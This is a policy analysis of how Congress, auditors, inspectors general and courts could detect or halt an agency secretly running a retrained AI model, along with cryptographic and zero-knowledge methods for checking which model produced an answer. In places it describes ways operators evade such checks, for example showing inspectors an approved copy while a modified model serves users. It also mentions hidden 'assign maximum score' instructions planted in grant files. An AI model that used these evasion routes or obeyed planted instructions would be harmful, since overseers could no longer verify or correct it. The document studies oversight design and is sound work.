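Article II of the Constitution gives the executive power to a single president. The administration argues that officials who exercise that power act for the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss them so that voters can hold one person responsible for what the government does. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court accepted this argument and held that Trump could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Court left a possible exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" (*Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor*, National Law Review, 2026).

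Inspectors general issue subpoenas and investigate suspected crimes, which seem to be executive powers. A defender of the notice law could answer that they only report and recommend, and that the president can still dismiss any of them after waiting 30 days and explaining why. This restriction is much lighter than the one the Court struck down, which barred the president from dismissing commissioners unless they had neglected their duties or done something similar.

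A later ruling gives this answer some support. In November 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington blocked the administration from removing the director of Voice of America without the advisory board approval that Congress required. The judges reasoned that the president keeps control because he can dismiss the board's members, according to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026). The decision shows Congress can still require some steps before a removal. But it involved a lower official whom a board removes, whereas the president appoints and dismisses the main inspectors general.

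The same appeals court is considering a case about the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how counterterrorism programs affect Americans' privacy. The board would be a natural body to examine an agency's use of a model that compiled files on people. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum. Two of them sued, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

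In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the two members. He wrote that unlimited removal power would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. On July 1 the D.C. Circuit put his order on hold, reasoning that the law creating the board does not explicitly limit removals, according to Bloomberg Law. The appeal then waited for *Slaughter*. By November 2026 the members' lawyer was arguing to the judges that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's executive office (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

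Walton's point applies to inspectors general too. A watchdog whom the president can fire without notice has a strong reason to avoid findings that would embarrass him. The administration answers that a watchdog nobody can fire may abuse its powers, and that voters could not correct it. The notice rule is a compromise between these concerns, but Reyes's ruling leaves it weak because a president who ignored it did not have to reinstate anyone.

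Career staff would do most of an inspection, and they have more protection than the officials who lead it. In July 2026 another federal appeals court blocked the firing of 19 intelligence officers who had worked on diversity programs, because the government had not let them appeal or seek reassignment, according to Townhall. Most civil servants who suffer retaliation for reporting wrongdoing take their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, although separate rules cover many intelligence employees. The National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* warned that, after *Slaughter*, a president might be able to replace the board's members with loyalists.

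## What can Congress, its auditors and the courts find out or compel?

Congress can pass a law to stop an agency from using an AI model, and a federal judge can order it to stop. But neither has a routine way to find out that an agency has changed a model on a classified network, so both depend mainly on what people inside the executive branch tell them. The table shows what each body can find out and what it can compel. The surveillance court in the last row is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises some intelligence collection in secret.

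| Body | Could it learn that an unapproved model was running? | Could it order a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Yes, if the agency, an inspector general or a whistleblower tells them | No |
| Congress as a whole | Through its committees | Yes, by passing a law, over a veto if necessary |
| Government Accountability Office | Possibly at the Pentagon, but probably not in an intelligence operation | No |
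| Ordinary federal courts | Only if someone with a right to sue already has evidence | Yes |
| Surveillance court | Yes, within the surveillance it supervises | Yes, for that surveillance |

### Notice to the intelligence committees

Section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the president to ensure that agencies keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. This includes significant planned activities and any illegal ones. Agencies must also give the committees the material they request, with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods.

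The law doesn't define "significant". If an agency retrained a model so that it no longer refused to compile political files on Americans, its lawyers could call the change a software update and not report it. The reporting duty also covers only intelligence activities. The armed services committees oversee a model that a military command uses to plan supply routes, and they rely on a patchwork of narrower reporting rules.

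The president can tell even fewer people about a covert action, an operation meant to influence events abroad while hiding the US role. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit the details to the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee, eight members of Congress in all. He must then tell the other committee members that he has done so and give them a general description of the action.

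Presidents have limited briefings on other subjects to a few members of Congress too. After 2001 the Bush administration told only a handful of members about the NSA's warrantless surveillance. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was one of them. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the program because he could not consult staff or lawyers. A senator told in such a briefing that a model's hash had changed would also have to judge what that meant without their help.

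Whistleblowers can give the committees information that the agency has not shared. Currently, the director can delay an intelligence employee's direct complaint to a committee by not giving the required security instructions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that still needed a full Senate vote when the committee reported it in May, would let the employee go ahead if no instructions arrived within seven days.

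### Special access programs

Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the defense secretary to report every year on the Pentagon's special access programs to the armed services and appropriations committees. Before starting a new program, the secretary must notify the committees and wait 30 days.

The secretary can leave information out of a report after deciding that including it would harm national security. The secretary must still give the information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Officials call a program handled this way a waived program. Most committee members may not know that it exists, and the few who do generally can't discuss it with their usual staff.

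These reports describe programs, their costs and their main milestones. They would show that a program was buying an AI system. But an agency could replace the model inside an existing program without starting a new program, so the 30-day wait would not apply.

Knowledge of these programs is also divided between committees. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee complained of "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programs "that impede oversight". The complaint concerned space programs, where the defense committees had supported giving members of the intelligence committees one-time access to selected military programs. The same divisions could impede oversight of a model that processes intelligence reports and helps choose military targets.

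### Hearings, subpoenas and money

A congressional committee can question officials in a closed hearing and demand records. In 2009, the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating the CIA's interrogation of prisoners. Its staff read more than six million pages of CIA records, but they had to do it in a CIA building on computers that the CIA supplied.

Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said in 2014 that CIA personnel had removed about 920 documents or pages from that system in 2010. The CIA's inspector general later found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network. The committee still published a summary of more than 500 pages. Staff who wanted to examine a classified model would probably also have to work on the agency's machines.

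Subpoenas are harder to enforce against officials than against companies. A chamber can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it generally declines when the president has claimed executive privilege. The chamber can also sue, but civil suits are slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after a new president had taken office.

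Congress has more power over money. It can prohibit spending on something or withhold funds until an official does what it asks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), last year's defense law limits funds for a program to connect military sensors and forces until the defense secretary provides a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress. Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) notes that the Senate's defense bill for 2027 would restrict travel money until officials file reports. Congress could similarly withhold money for a classified model until an independent inspector had compared the model with the approved version.

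A condition like this doesn't have to be public. According to the Senate committee's report, the secret schedule of intelligence budgets has the legal status of public law. But a spending ban works only if Congress learns of violations. In 1984 Congress barred US intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. White House staff secretly arranged other funding, partly from arms sales to Iran, and the public did not find out until late 1986.

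The administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It has asked for the money through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But senators can strike provisions from a reconciliation bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a rule about inspecting models would be easier to put in an ordinary spending bill.

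### AI provisions for fiscal years 2026 and 2027

Congress makes most of its rules for military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defense policy law that often includes the intelligence authorization act. The version for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. None of the provisions below requires anyone to compare a running model with its approved version. The last column is an inference from what each provision covers.

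| Provision | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Would it reveal a secretly retrained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1533, defense law | In force | Assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems | Unlikely, because a Pentagon team sets the method and small systems fall outside the requirement |
| Section 1532, defense law | In force | Ban on DeepSeek and other AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | No, if the original model was American |
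| Section 6603, intelligence provisions | In force | Testing standards for publicly available models in classified environments | Only if the standards called for new tests after each change |
| Section 703, intelligence bill | Pending | Review of testing methods and a system for tracking security incidents | Unlikely, because the agency approved the change |
| Section 705, intelligence bill | Pending | Reports to the committees before any novel use of AI | Only if the agency considered the use novel |
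| AI incident program, House defense bill | Pending | A system for reporting and fixing AI problems | Only if someone reported the change as a problem |

Section 1533 comes closest to a general inspection requirement. The team must finish its assessment framework by June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so this rule would not require the Pentagon to assess the retrained model if 40 analysts used it. Basumallik and colleagues worry about such cases because some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

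The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who reports to Emil Michael, leads the team, so the assessments would not be independent of the department. But the Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of each major milestone. Members could ask at those briefings whether anyone checks the deployed files, and whether a change in what a model refuses to do triggers a new assessment.

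Section 6603 is the provision most clearly about classified networks. According to the Congressional Research Service, it calls for standards covering a model's "performance, efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness, and trustworthiness". A test of lawfulness could well include requests for political files on Americans. The rule applies only within the intelligence community, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* notes, so an ordinary military command does not have to follow it.

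Congress has written less about what vendors must agree to. Section 6602 directs intelligence officials to adopt policies and contract terms that help agencies share AI systems. A pending defense provision that Field describes would stop contractors from training commercial models on government data. Neither would reveal to a developer or Congress that an agency had altered a model's weights.

Congress can exclude a model from the Pentagon's networks, as it did in section 1532, although the secretary can waive that ban case by case for purposes such as counterterrorism. Section 711 of the pending intelligence bill would ban models found to have generated sexual images of children or nonconsensual intimate images of adults, unless the agency adds safeguards or the supplier fixes the fault. A ban on unapproved versions would be harder to enforce, because an unapproved version could have the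 same maker and product name as the approved one.

Section 702 of the intelligence bill would also require the Director of National Intelligence to tell Congress which AI tools help inform lethal targeting, what they do and how much autonomy they have. Section 703 would require the director to consider rules for AI agents (systems that act on a computer as well as answer questions). One of these rules would require an agency to give notice of changes to an agent that might affect another intelligence agency's information. An overseer would want similar notice, but this notice would go to the agency that owns the information, not to Congress.

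An existing rule on autonomous weapons could be a better model. When the Pentagon waives its policy on these weapons, it must notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days, give its reasons and say how long it expects the waiver to last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

The House passed its 2027 defense bill on July 22, but Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Staff began working out a compromise in September. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that neither chamber was likely to vote on the compromise before December. It forecast that the bill would still become law, but said Democrats would take control of both chambers in January and had promised intense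 oversight of the Pentagon. In early December, negotiators were still working on government funding beyond December 11, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026).

### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is more independent of the president than an inspector general is. Only Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general. GAO also has a broad legal right to agency records, which it used this year to examine the Pentagon's oversight of AI.

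Section 716 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code sets out how GAO can sue an agency that refuses to hand over a record. Suppose GAO asks the Pentagon for a log of which models its servers have loaded and gets no answer within a reasonable time. The comptroller general can then send the defense secretary a written demand, and the secretary has 20 days to respond. If the secretary still doesn't provide the log, GAO can report the refusal to Congress, the president and other officials, and sue 20 days after that report. If the demand went out on March 1, GAO could sue on April 10 at the earliest.

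The president can prevent that lawsuit if the log relates to activities he has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. He or his budget director can also block it for some other records, such as internal deliberations, by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work.

In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Cheney for records of his energy task force. A judge ruled that the comptroller general had no standing, and GAO did not appeal. Congress passed a law in 2017 to strengthen GAO's right to sue.

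Separate rules govern GAO's access to intelligence agencies. The CIA largely kept GAO out for decades, and in 2010 Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to write a directive on access. The directive, issued in 2011, encourages cooperation but generally bars agencies from giving GAO information for reviews of core activities such as collection, analysis and counterintelligence. That restriction would probably apply to a review of a model that compiles files on Americans for an intelligence agency. GAO would have a better chance of getting information about a military logistics model.

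GAO cannot order an agency to turn a model off, because only Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive power to such an official. The same arrangement protects the comptroller general from the president.

### Who could sue over a secret model?

A federal judge can act only if someone with standing brings a case. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The people in the political files might have such an injury, but they probably wouldn't know about it.

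In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government was probably intercepting their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing to sue because they could not show that interception had happened or was "certainly impending". Someone who suspected that a retrained model had compiled a file on them would face the same objection.

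Courts may bar plaintiffs from using secret evidence they obtained by accident. In 2004 the government mistakenly gave lawyers for the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity, a secret document that reportedly showed the government had wiretapped them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that they could not use the document, or their memories of it, to prove they had standing to sue.

A developer has a better chance of getting into court. Anthropic could sue because the Pentagon had openly harmed its business. But a public dispute over a contract may not reveal what is on a secret network. At a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Judge Lin asked whether any agencies had expanded their use of Claude. The government's lawyer objected that the question called for confidential information and said he was not authorized to answer that day (Parloff, 2026). Anthropic thought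 the answer was relevant but did not want to delay a final ruling.

A developer that sued an agency for retraining its model in breach of contract would usually seek money, which would not restore the approved weights.

Criminal defendants have standing to challenge the case against them. If prosecutors used a model's output, the Classified Information Procedures Act would let a judge review classified evidence privately and decide what the defense should receive. To challenge the use of the model, the defense would first have to learn that one had been involved.

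Anyone denied records under the Freedom of Information Act can sue without showing any other injury. A requester could ask for the hash of a running model, but the act exempts properly classified information. An agency can also refuse to confirm that a record exists, and judges often accept its sworn explanation.

### State secrets and clearances

The government may still be able to withhold evidence from a plaintiff who has standing. The main case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which began when an Air Force bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report.

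Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. If the judge accepts the claim, neither side can use the evidence, and the judge may have to dismiss a case that can't continue without it.

The Air Force later declassified the accident report, and a victim's daughter found it in 2000. It described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. The families argued that the government had deceived the courts, but a federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2005, accepting that even ordinary details about the aircraft could have been sensitive at the time.

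An agency might similarly argue that foreign spies could learn something from knowing that it had changed a model. That could be true, and a judge who knows little about AI would find it hard to disagree. But a judge can read secret evidence in private and needs no technical expertise to compare two hashes. The judge would, however, need a specialist's help to understand what a changed hash means for the model's behavior.

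The privilege can also defeat a contractor's claim. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two companies were developing a stealth aircraft for the Navy, which canceled the contract. The companies blamed their delays on the government, which they said had withheld secret technology. The Supreme Court held that no court could safely resolve that claim and left both sides where they had been when the suit began. An agency could use this precedent against a developer who claimed that the agency had secretly altered a model.

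Federal judges can read classified material without a clearance, but the plaintiff's lawyers and AI experts cannot. Judges rarely order an agency to clear them because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the 1988 decision on clearances. The Supreme Court wrote in that case that judges are reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could try to give courts a way to appoint cleared experts in cases about AI models, though the executive branch might challenge such a law.

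### What the surveillance court sees

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court avoids several of these obstacles because the government has to seek its approval. Congress created the court in 1978 to review applications for surveillance inside the United States, and later gave it a role in approving rules for larger collection programs. The chief justice selects its members from ordinary federal judges. They meet in secure rooms, read classified descriptions of how systems work and usually hear only from the government. Since 2015 they have also been able to call on cleared outside lawyers and technical experts.

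In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court about a serious error in the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records. The court had allowed analysts to search the records only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. But an automated system had been comparing new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met that standard.

Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA had "so frequently and systemically violated" the rules that this part of the program had never worked properly. For about six months, he made the agency get the court's approval before searching for each number, except in emergencies. The NSA explained that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. The same could easily be true of a classified AI system whose weights, filters and databases come from different suppliers.

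Two years later, the government disclosed that the NSA was collecting internet messages in bundles, some of which included messages sent entirely within the United States. The NSA examined a sample of 50,440 bundles and individual messages. From the results, Judge John Bates estimated that the agency was collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. He ruled that its procedures for handling the bundles were unlawful. He gave the government 30 days to fix them or stop that part of the collection, and the NSA changed its procedures.

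These cases show that judges can understand a secret technical system well enough to restrict it. The court could in principle require an agency to name the approved model it uses to search surveillance data, and to report any change. No published order appears to do this. The court would have no authority over a model that works only with informants' reports or military plans.

The court has no inspectors of its own, and in both cases it learned of the problem from the government. Its rules require the government to report violations promptly, but the phone-record searches had gone on for more than two years before it did so. An inspector general can sometimes investigate instead. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The court then ordered the FBI to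 explain how it would prevent more.

Most government lawyers would refuse to knowingly deceive a federal judge by hiding a retrained model from this court. But the lawyers who write to the court rely on what the agency's engineers tell them, and the engineers might not mention the change.

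## Can a match be shown to the public without revealing secrets?

A cleared inspector who finds that a classified model matches its approved version can tell the public so in one word, which reveals very little about the model. The public has to trust the inspector. Newer cryptographic proofs can replace part of that trust, but they are limited on a network where even the questions are secret.

### A sealed commitment

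Before an inspection, the auditors could publish a hash of the approved version's manifest. With a plain hash, though, anyone who can guess the manifest's contents can hash the guess and compare. If an agency secretly ran an unmodified open model, an outsider could try the popular models on Hugging Face until one matched.

The auditors can add a long random number to the manifest, hash the two together and publish only the result, which cryptographers call a commitment. Outsiders can't test guesses about the manifest without the random number, and the auditors can't later pretend that they approved a different manifest, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second one that gives the same hash.

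In the running example, the approved file has the hash e65a. Suppose the commitment to its manifest is 7d20. The auditors give the manifest and the random number to cleared inspectors, who recompute 7d20 to confirm that they have the right manifest. The inspectors then hash the files on the servers and compare the results with the manifest. They publish a signed statement with the date, the commitment and either "match" or "no match".

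### What one word can leak

A foreign intelligence service would learn from a published "no match" that the agency had changed its model, and might infer from the date that an operation began that week. Separate reports for each site would also show which offices use the model. The agency could reduce both risks by publishing one result for all its sites on fixed dates. Fixed dates would also stop it from publishing only the good results, since outsiders would notice a missing report. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule for treaties, under which a state's refusal to cooperate could count as a violation.

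Each new approved version needs a new commitment, so publishing them would show how often the agency updates its model. To hide this, the auditors could publish a new commitment every quarter, even if nothing had changed. If they use a new random number each time, the same manifest gives a hash that looks unrelated to the last one.

Yes-or-no answers reveal more if outsiders can choose the questions, because 20 answers can pick out one possibility from about a million. Inspectors should compare the model on the servers only with a version fixed in advance, and decline to say whether it is, for example, the one a company released in June.

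The public would still have to trust that the auditors committed to the version they tested, and that the inspectors saw all the servers and signed without pressure. A joint team from two departments would help guard against such pressure. A court or a new administration could also open the commitment years later and compare the manifest with any surviving files or logs.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

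Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Under a treaty to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Radiation measurements could confirm this, but they could also reveal the warhead's design.

The usual solution in warhead inspections is an information barrier, a closed box that contains the detector and a computer and shows only a green or red light. The computer may check for general attributes, such as weapons-grade plutonium, or compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Template comparison is closer to checking an AI model against its approved version.

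Both sides have to trust the box, just as they have to trust the laptop that hashes a model's files. The host has to be sure that the box doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that the green light doesn't come on whether or not there is a match.

Britain and Norway began working on this together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played a state with nuclear weapons and the British played inspectors from a state without them, reversing their real roles. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how a host can let inspectors into a sensitive site while protecting its secrets. The two countries also jointly developed an information barrier so that specialists on both sides would understand its parts.

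*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) uses the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The protocol never records the secret measurement, so it doesn't need a barrier to hide it.

The host secretly preloads each detector with a starting count, then sends neutrons through the warhead onto the detectors. The host chooses the starting counts so that a genuine warhead will bring each total to an agreed number. Suppose the agreed number is 5,000 and a genuine warhead would add 2,000 at one detector. The host preloads 3,000, and the inspector sees about 5,000 and learns nothing about the 2,000. A fake that let 2,400 neutrons through would bring the total to 5,400. Chance alone usually shifts a count of this size by about 70, so the difference would stand out.

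A dishonest host could preload one set of detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares one set for the template warhead and one for the object under test, and the inspector decides at random whether to swap them. If the host has tailored the sets, the inspector will swap them half the time, and the totals will be wrong. After five rounds with new detectors, the host has about a 3% chance of escaping detection.

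The 2014 study tested the idea only in computer simulations of an unclassified object made of metal and plastic. In 2016 Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a physical version and used it to tell apart arrangements of aluminum and steel cubes. Neither test involved a real warhead.

### How a model differs from a warhead

A model is easier to compare than a warhead because a hash gives an exact answer, while a neutron count gives a statistical one. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash. It is also easier to ensure that the template, the reference used for comparison, is genuine. Warhead inspectors have to worry that the host's template is a fake, and one proposed remedy is to take it from a randomly chosen deployed missile. Model auditors can commit to the exact files they tested before the agency receives them.

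A warhead in the inspector's container can't also be on a missile, but an operator can show inspectors a perfect copy of the approved model while a different one answers the staff. Dismantling a warhead also settles the matter permanently, whereas a model stays in use after the inspectors leave. Warhead research therefore helps most with designing trusted equipment and reports that reveal little. It doesn't show how to confirm that the answers people receive come from the approved file.

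### Proving that a model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof for a neural network makes that connection for one answer at a time. It shows that a model with the committed weights produces a particular answer to a particular question. The main steps are:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The operator runs the model and records the whole calculation as whole numbers, including every multiplication, sum and rounding.
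3. The operator commits to this record, so that nobody can change it afterward.
4. The proof program turns the rules of the calculation into equations and tests them at random points.
5. The program mixes in random numbers so that the values it discloses reveal nothing about the weights.

The fourth step makes it possible to check billions of operations quickly. If the record contains an error, the two sides of some equation describe different curves, and two different curves of degree 3 meet at no more than three points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) picks the test points from about 2 × 10³⁷ possible values, so a false record has almost no chance of passing. A hash of the record so far determines each point, so the operator can't choose a convenient one and the verifier doesn't have to be present.

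### What proofs cost now

Until this year, such proofs were far too slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cited a system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proofs for a 16-token text took 104 to 526 seconds even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, depending on the model's size. As recently as April, in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Bicakci wrote that such proofs require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of weights.

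On November 2 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it developed with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve works with a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. One H100 chip can process about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Proving takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary use.

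Solberg's system, also from November, took 92.5 seconds to produce a proof for 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-weight model. This was about 50 times as long as running the model, and the proof cost 6.4 cents at public cloud prices. It covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words and where the model stops. But the system lacks the masking in the fifth step, so about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. It therefore suits open models, or auditors allowed to see the weights.

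Other researchers save time by proving only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run on a model with 70 billion weights. According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, that run proved 5 of the calculation's 163 blocks, so it would probably miss a change confined to one block. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme that commits to a calculation in milliseconds and then opens a few paths through the network. Each proof reveals the weights along those paths, which a developer with a secret model would not want.

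The table compares four systems, including the earlier zkLLM (2024). They ran on different machines, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Weights in the model | What it processed | Time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, with one token checked in each | 223 seconds | Yes |
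| Seal, Then Sample | 70 billion | 5 of 163 blocks | 1,259 seconds | No |

### Whole numbers and ordinary arithmetic

Sable and FlashProve prove answers from a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers. Companies normally run models with floating-point numbers, which behave like decimals with limited precision, and the two versions don't always choose the same word. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version differs from the ordinary one at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model at every position.

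An agency that wanted these proofs would have to give its staff the whole-number version, and auditors would have to test that same version. It may perform slightly worse than the original. Solberg's versions of two newer models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on two standard tests. FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, which is too few for most intelligence reports.

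Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid the switch by proving ordinary floating-point calculations to within a tolerance. Song reports full-strength proofs only for models with up to 0.6 billion weights. The design is also meant to catch companies that cheat to save computing, so its default settings would accept a reply in which the provider had replaced just under half the tokens. Those settings could miss the removal of a refusal, which may show only in the first few words of an answer.

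### When the questions are secret too

To check a FlashProve proof, a person needs the commitment, the question and the answer, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). On a classified network, the question and answer are usually secret.

An agency could still prove how its model answers published test questions, such as the auditors' 200 requests for political files on Americans. At 110 tokens a second, one chip could process all 200 in about half an hour if each filled the 1,024-token window. FlashProve can check every token of a reply at about the same speed, but to a looser standard. Anyone could then confirm that the committed model refuses 184 of the requests, without learning its weights.

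The agency could produce those proofs with the approved model while its analysts used the retrained one. Song acknowledges that a proof shows the provider has a valid record of the calculation but doesn't show which chip did the work.

The proofs would be more useful inside the network. An inspector could pick answers at random from the analysts' own files and ask the operator to prove that the approved model wrote them. If the retrained model had written a tenth of the answers, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. At Solberg's price, 50 proofs would cost $3.20. At 50 times the ordinary cost, routinely proving one in every 100 answers would add 50% to the agency's computing bill, and proving one in 1,000 would add 5%.

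The inspector could tell the public that all 50 logged answers had valid proofs and keep the answers secret. Checking the proofs takes only an ordinary laptop, and the inspector doesn't have to rely on the operator's hardware. Replaying the answers on a reference copy of the model would give similar evidence with less computation, but proofs make more sense if the developer doesn't want inspectors to have its weights, or if nobody trusts the machine that would hold the copy.

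These reports could also leak information through failed or slow proofs. If rounding differences sometimes prevent an honest operator from producing a proof, each failure depends on the model's hidden calculations, and Song shows that an observer could learn something from enough failures. Infobae notes that the time a proof takes could also reveal something about the weights. An agency could publish only totals, on a fixed date, so that outsiders couldn't link a failure or delay to a particular request.

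### Designs for rival states

Baker and colleagues consider how two states could check each other's AI work when neither trusts the other's machines. They recommend using devices that both sides have examined and small clusters of computers that both can physically secure. A state would declare what its chips had done, and one of these clusters would rerun parts of that work to check whether the results matched.

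An agency and an outside overseer could copy this arrangement by putting a few servers in a room with two locks and giving each side one key. The agency would supply the logged requests and the overseer the approved weights. The servers would rerun a random sample of the requests and print only how many answers agreed, so the weights and requests would never leave the room. As with any replay, the inspector would also have to compare the logs with users' files.

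The study proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. Three are technical, and the others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and each state's own intelligence gathering. Intelligence gathering has no real equivalent within one country, because citizens don't have an agency to monitor their own government's data centers. A state that loses confidence in the other's reports can also withdraw from the agreement, which the public can't do.

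### A grant application with a receipt

Bicakci's proposal deals with an ordinary public agency that uses a language model to help score research grant applications. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Applicants want to know that the agency used the model it declared and that nobody altered their text.

In this design, the model runs in a trusted execution environment and produces a signed, dated record for each application. The record links a hash of the applicant's original file, a hash of the text that the model read, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the resulting evaluation. The two hashes can legitimately differ because the agency removes hidden instructions, such as "assign maximum score", before the model reads the file. The agency must list what it found in a report attached to the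 record. An appeals body can check all this for an applicant without showing the applicant the model or the rules. Bicakci stresses that the record doesn't show that the score was fair.

An intelligence agency could keep the same kind of record for every answer its model gives. Grant applicants can ask for a review, but the people named in secret files wouldn't know to ask, so an inspector would have to choose which records to check.

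## What would make these checks binding on the executive?

A check binds an agency if failing it stops the model or takes away something the agency needs, even when the agency's leaders want to carry on. No public US law appears to impose such a consequence for running a model that differs from its approved version. The existing checks are good at catching a unit that hides a change from its superiors, but they are much weaker against the head of an agency, and a president could probably avoid nearly all of them.

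### From a mismatch to a stopped model

An independent verifier in the data center might query a server and get c118, the hash of the model secretly retrained to compile political files on Americans, instead of the approved e65a. This detects the change but doesn't stop the model. Somebody has to report the result to a person who had no part in the change and has the power to switch the model off.

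Inspectors need access to the machines to detect a mismatch, and a way to report it that the people responsible can't block. Stopping the model takes legal authority or a machine that won't run the wrong file. In the United States, an inspector general can detect and report a mismatch, but only Congress, a court or the executive branch itself can stop the model. The official who granted the authorization to operate can withdraw it the same day, but that official works for the agency.

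### A unit acts without its superiors' knowledge

A team of 40 analysts persuades a contractor to load c118 on two of the agency's 500 servers, and nobody above the team leader knows. An inspector who checks 50 servers at random has a 19% chance of picking at least one of the two. A verifier that queries every server would detect the change within an hour, and an administrator might see an unexplained restart in the logs.

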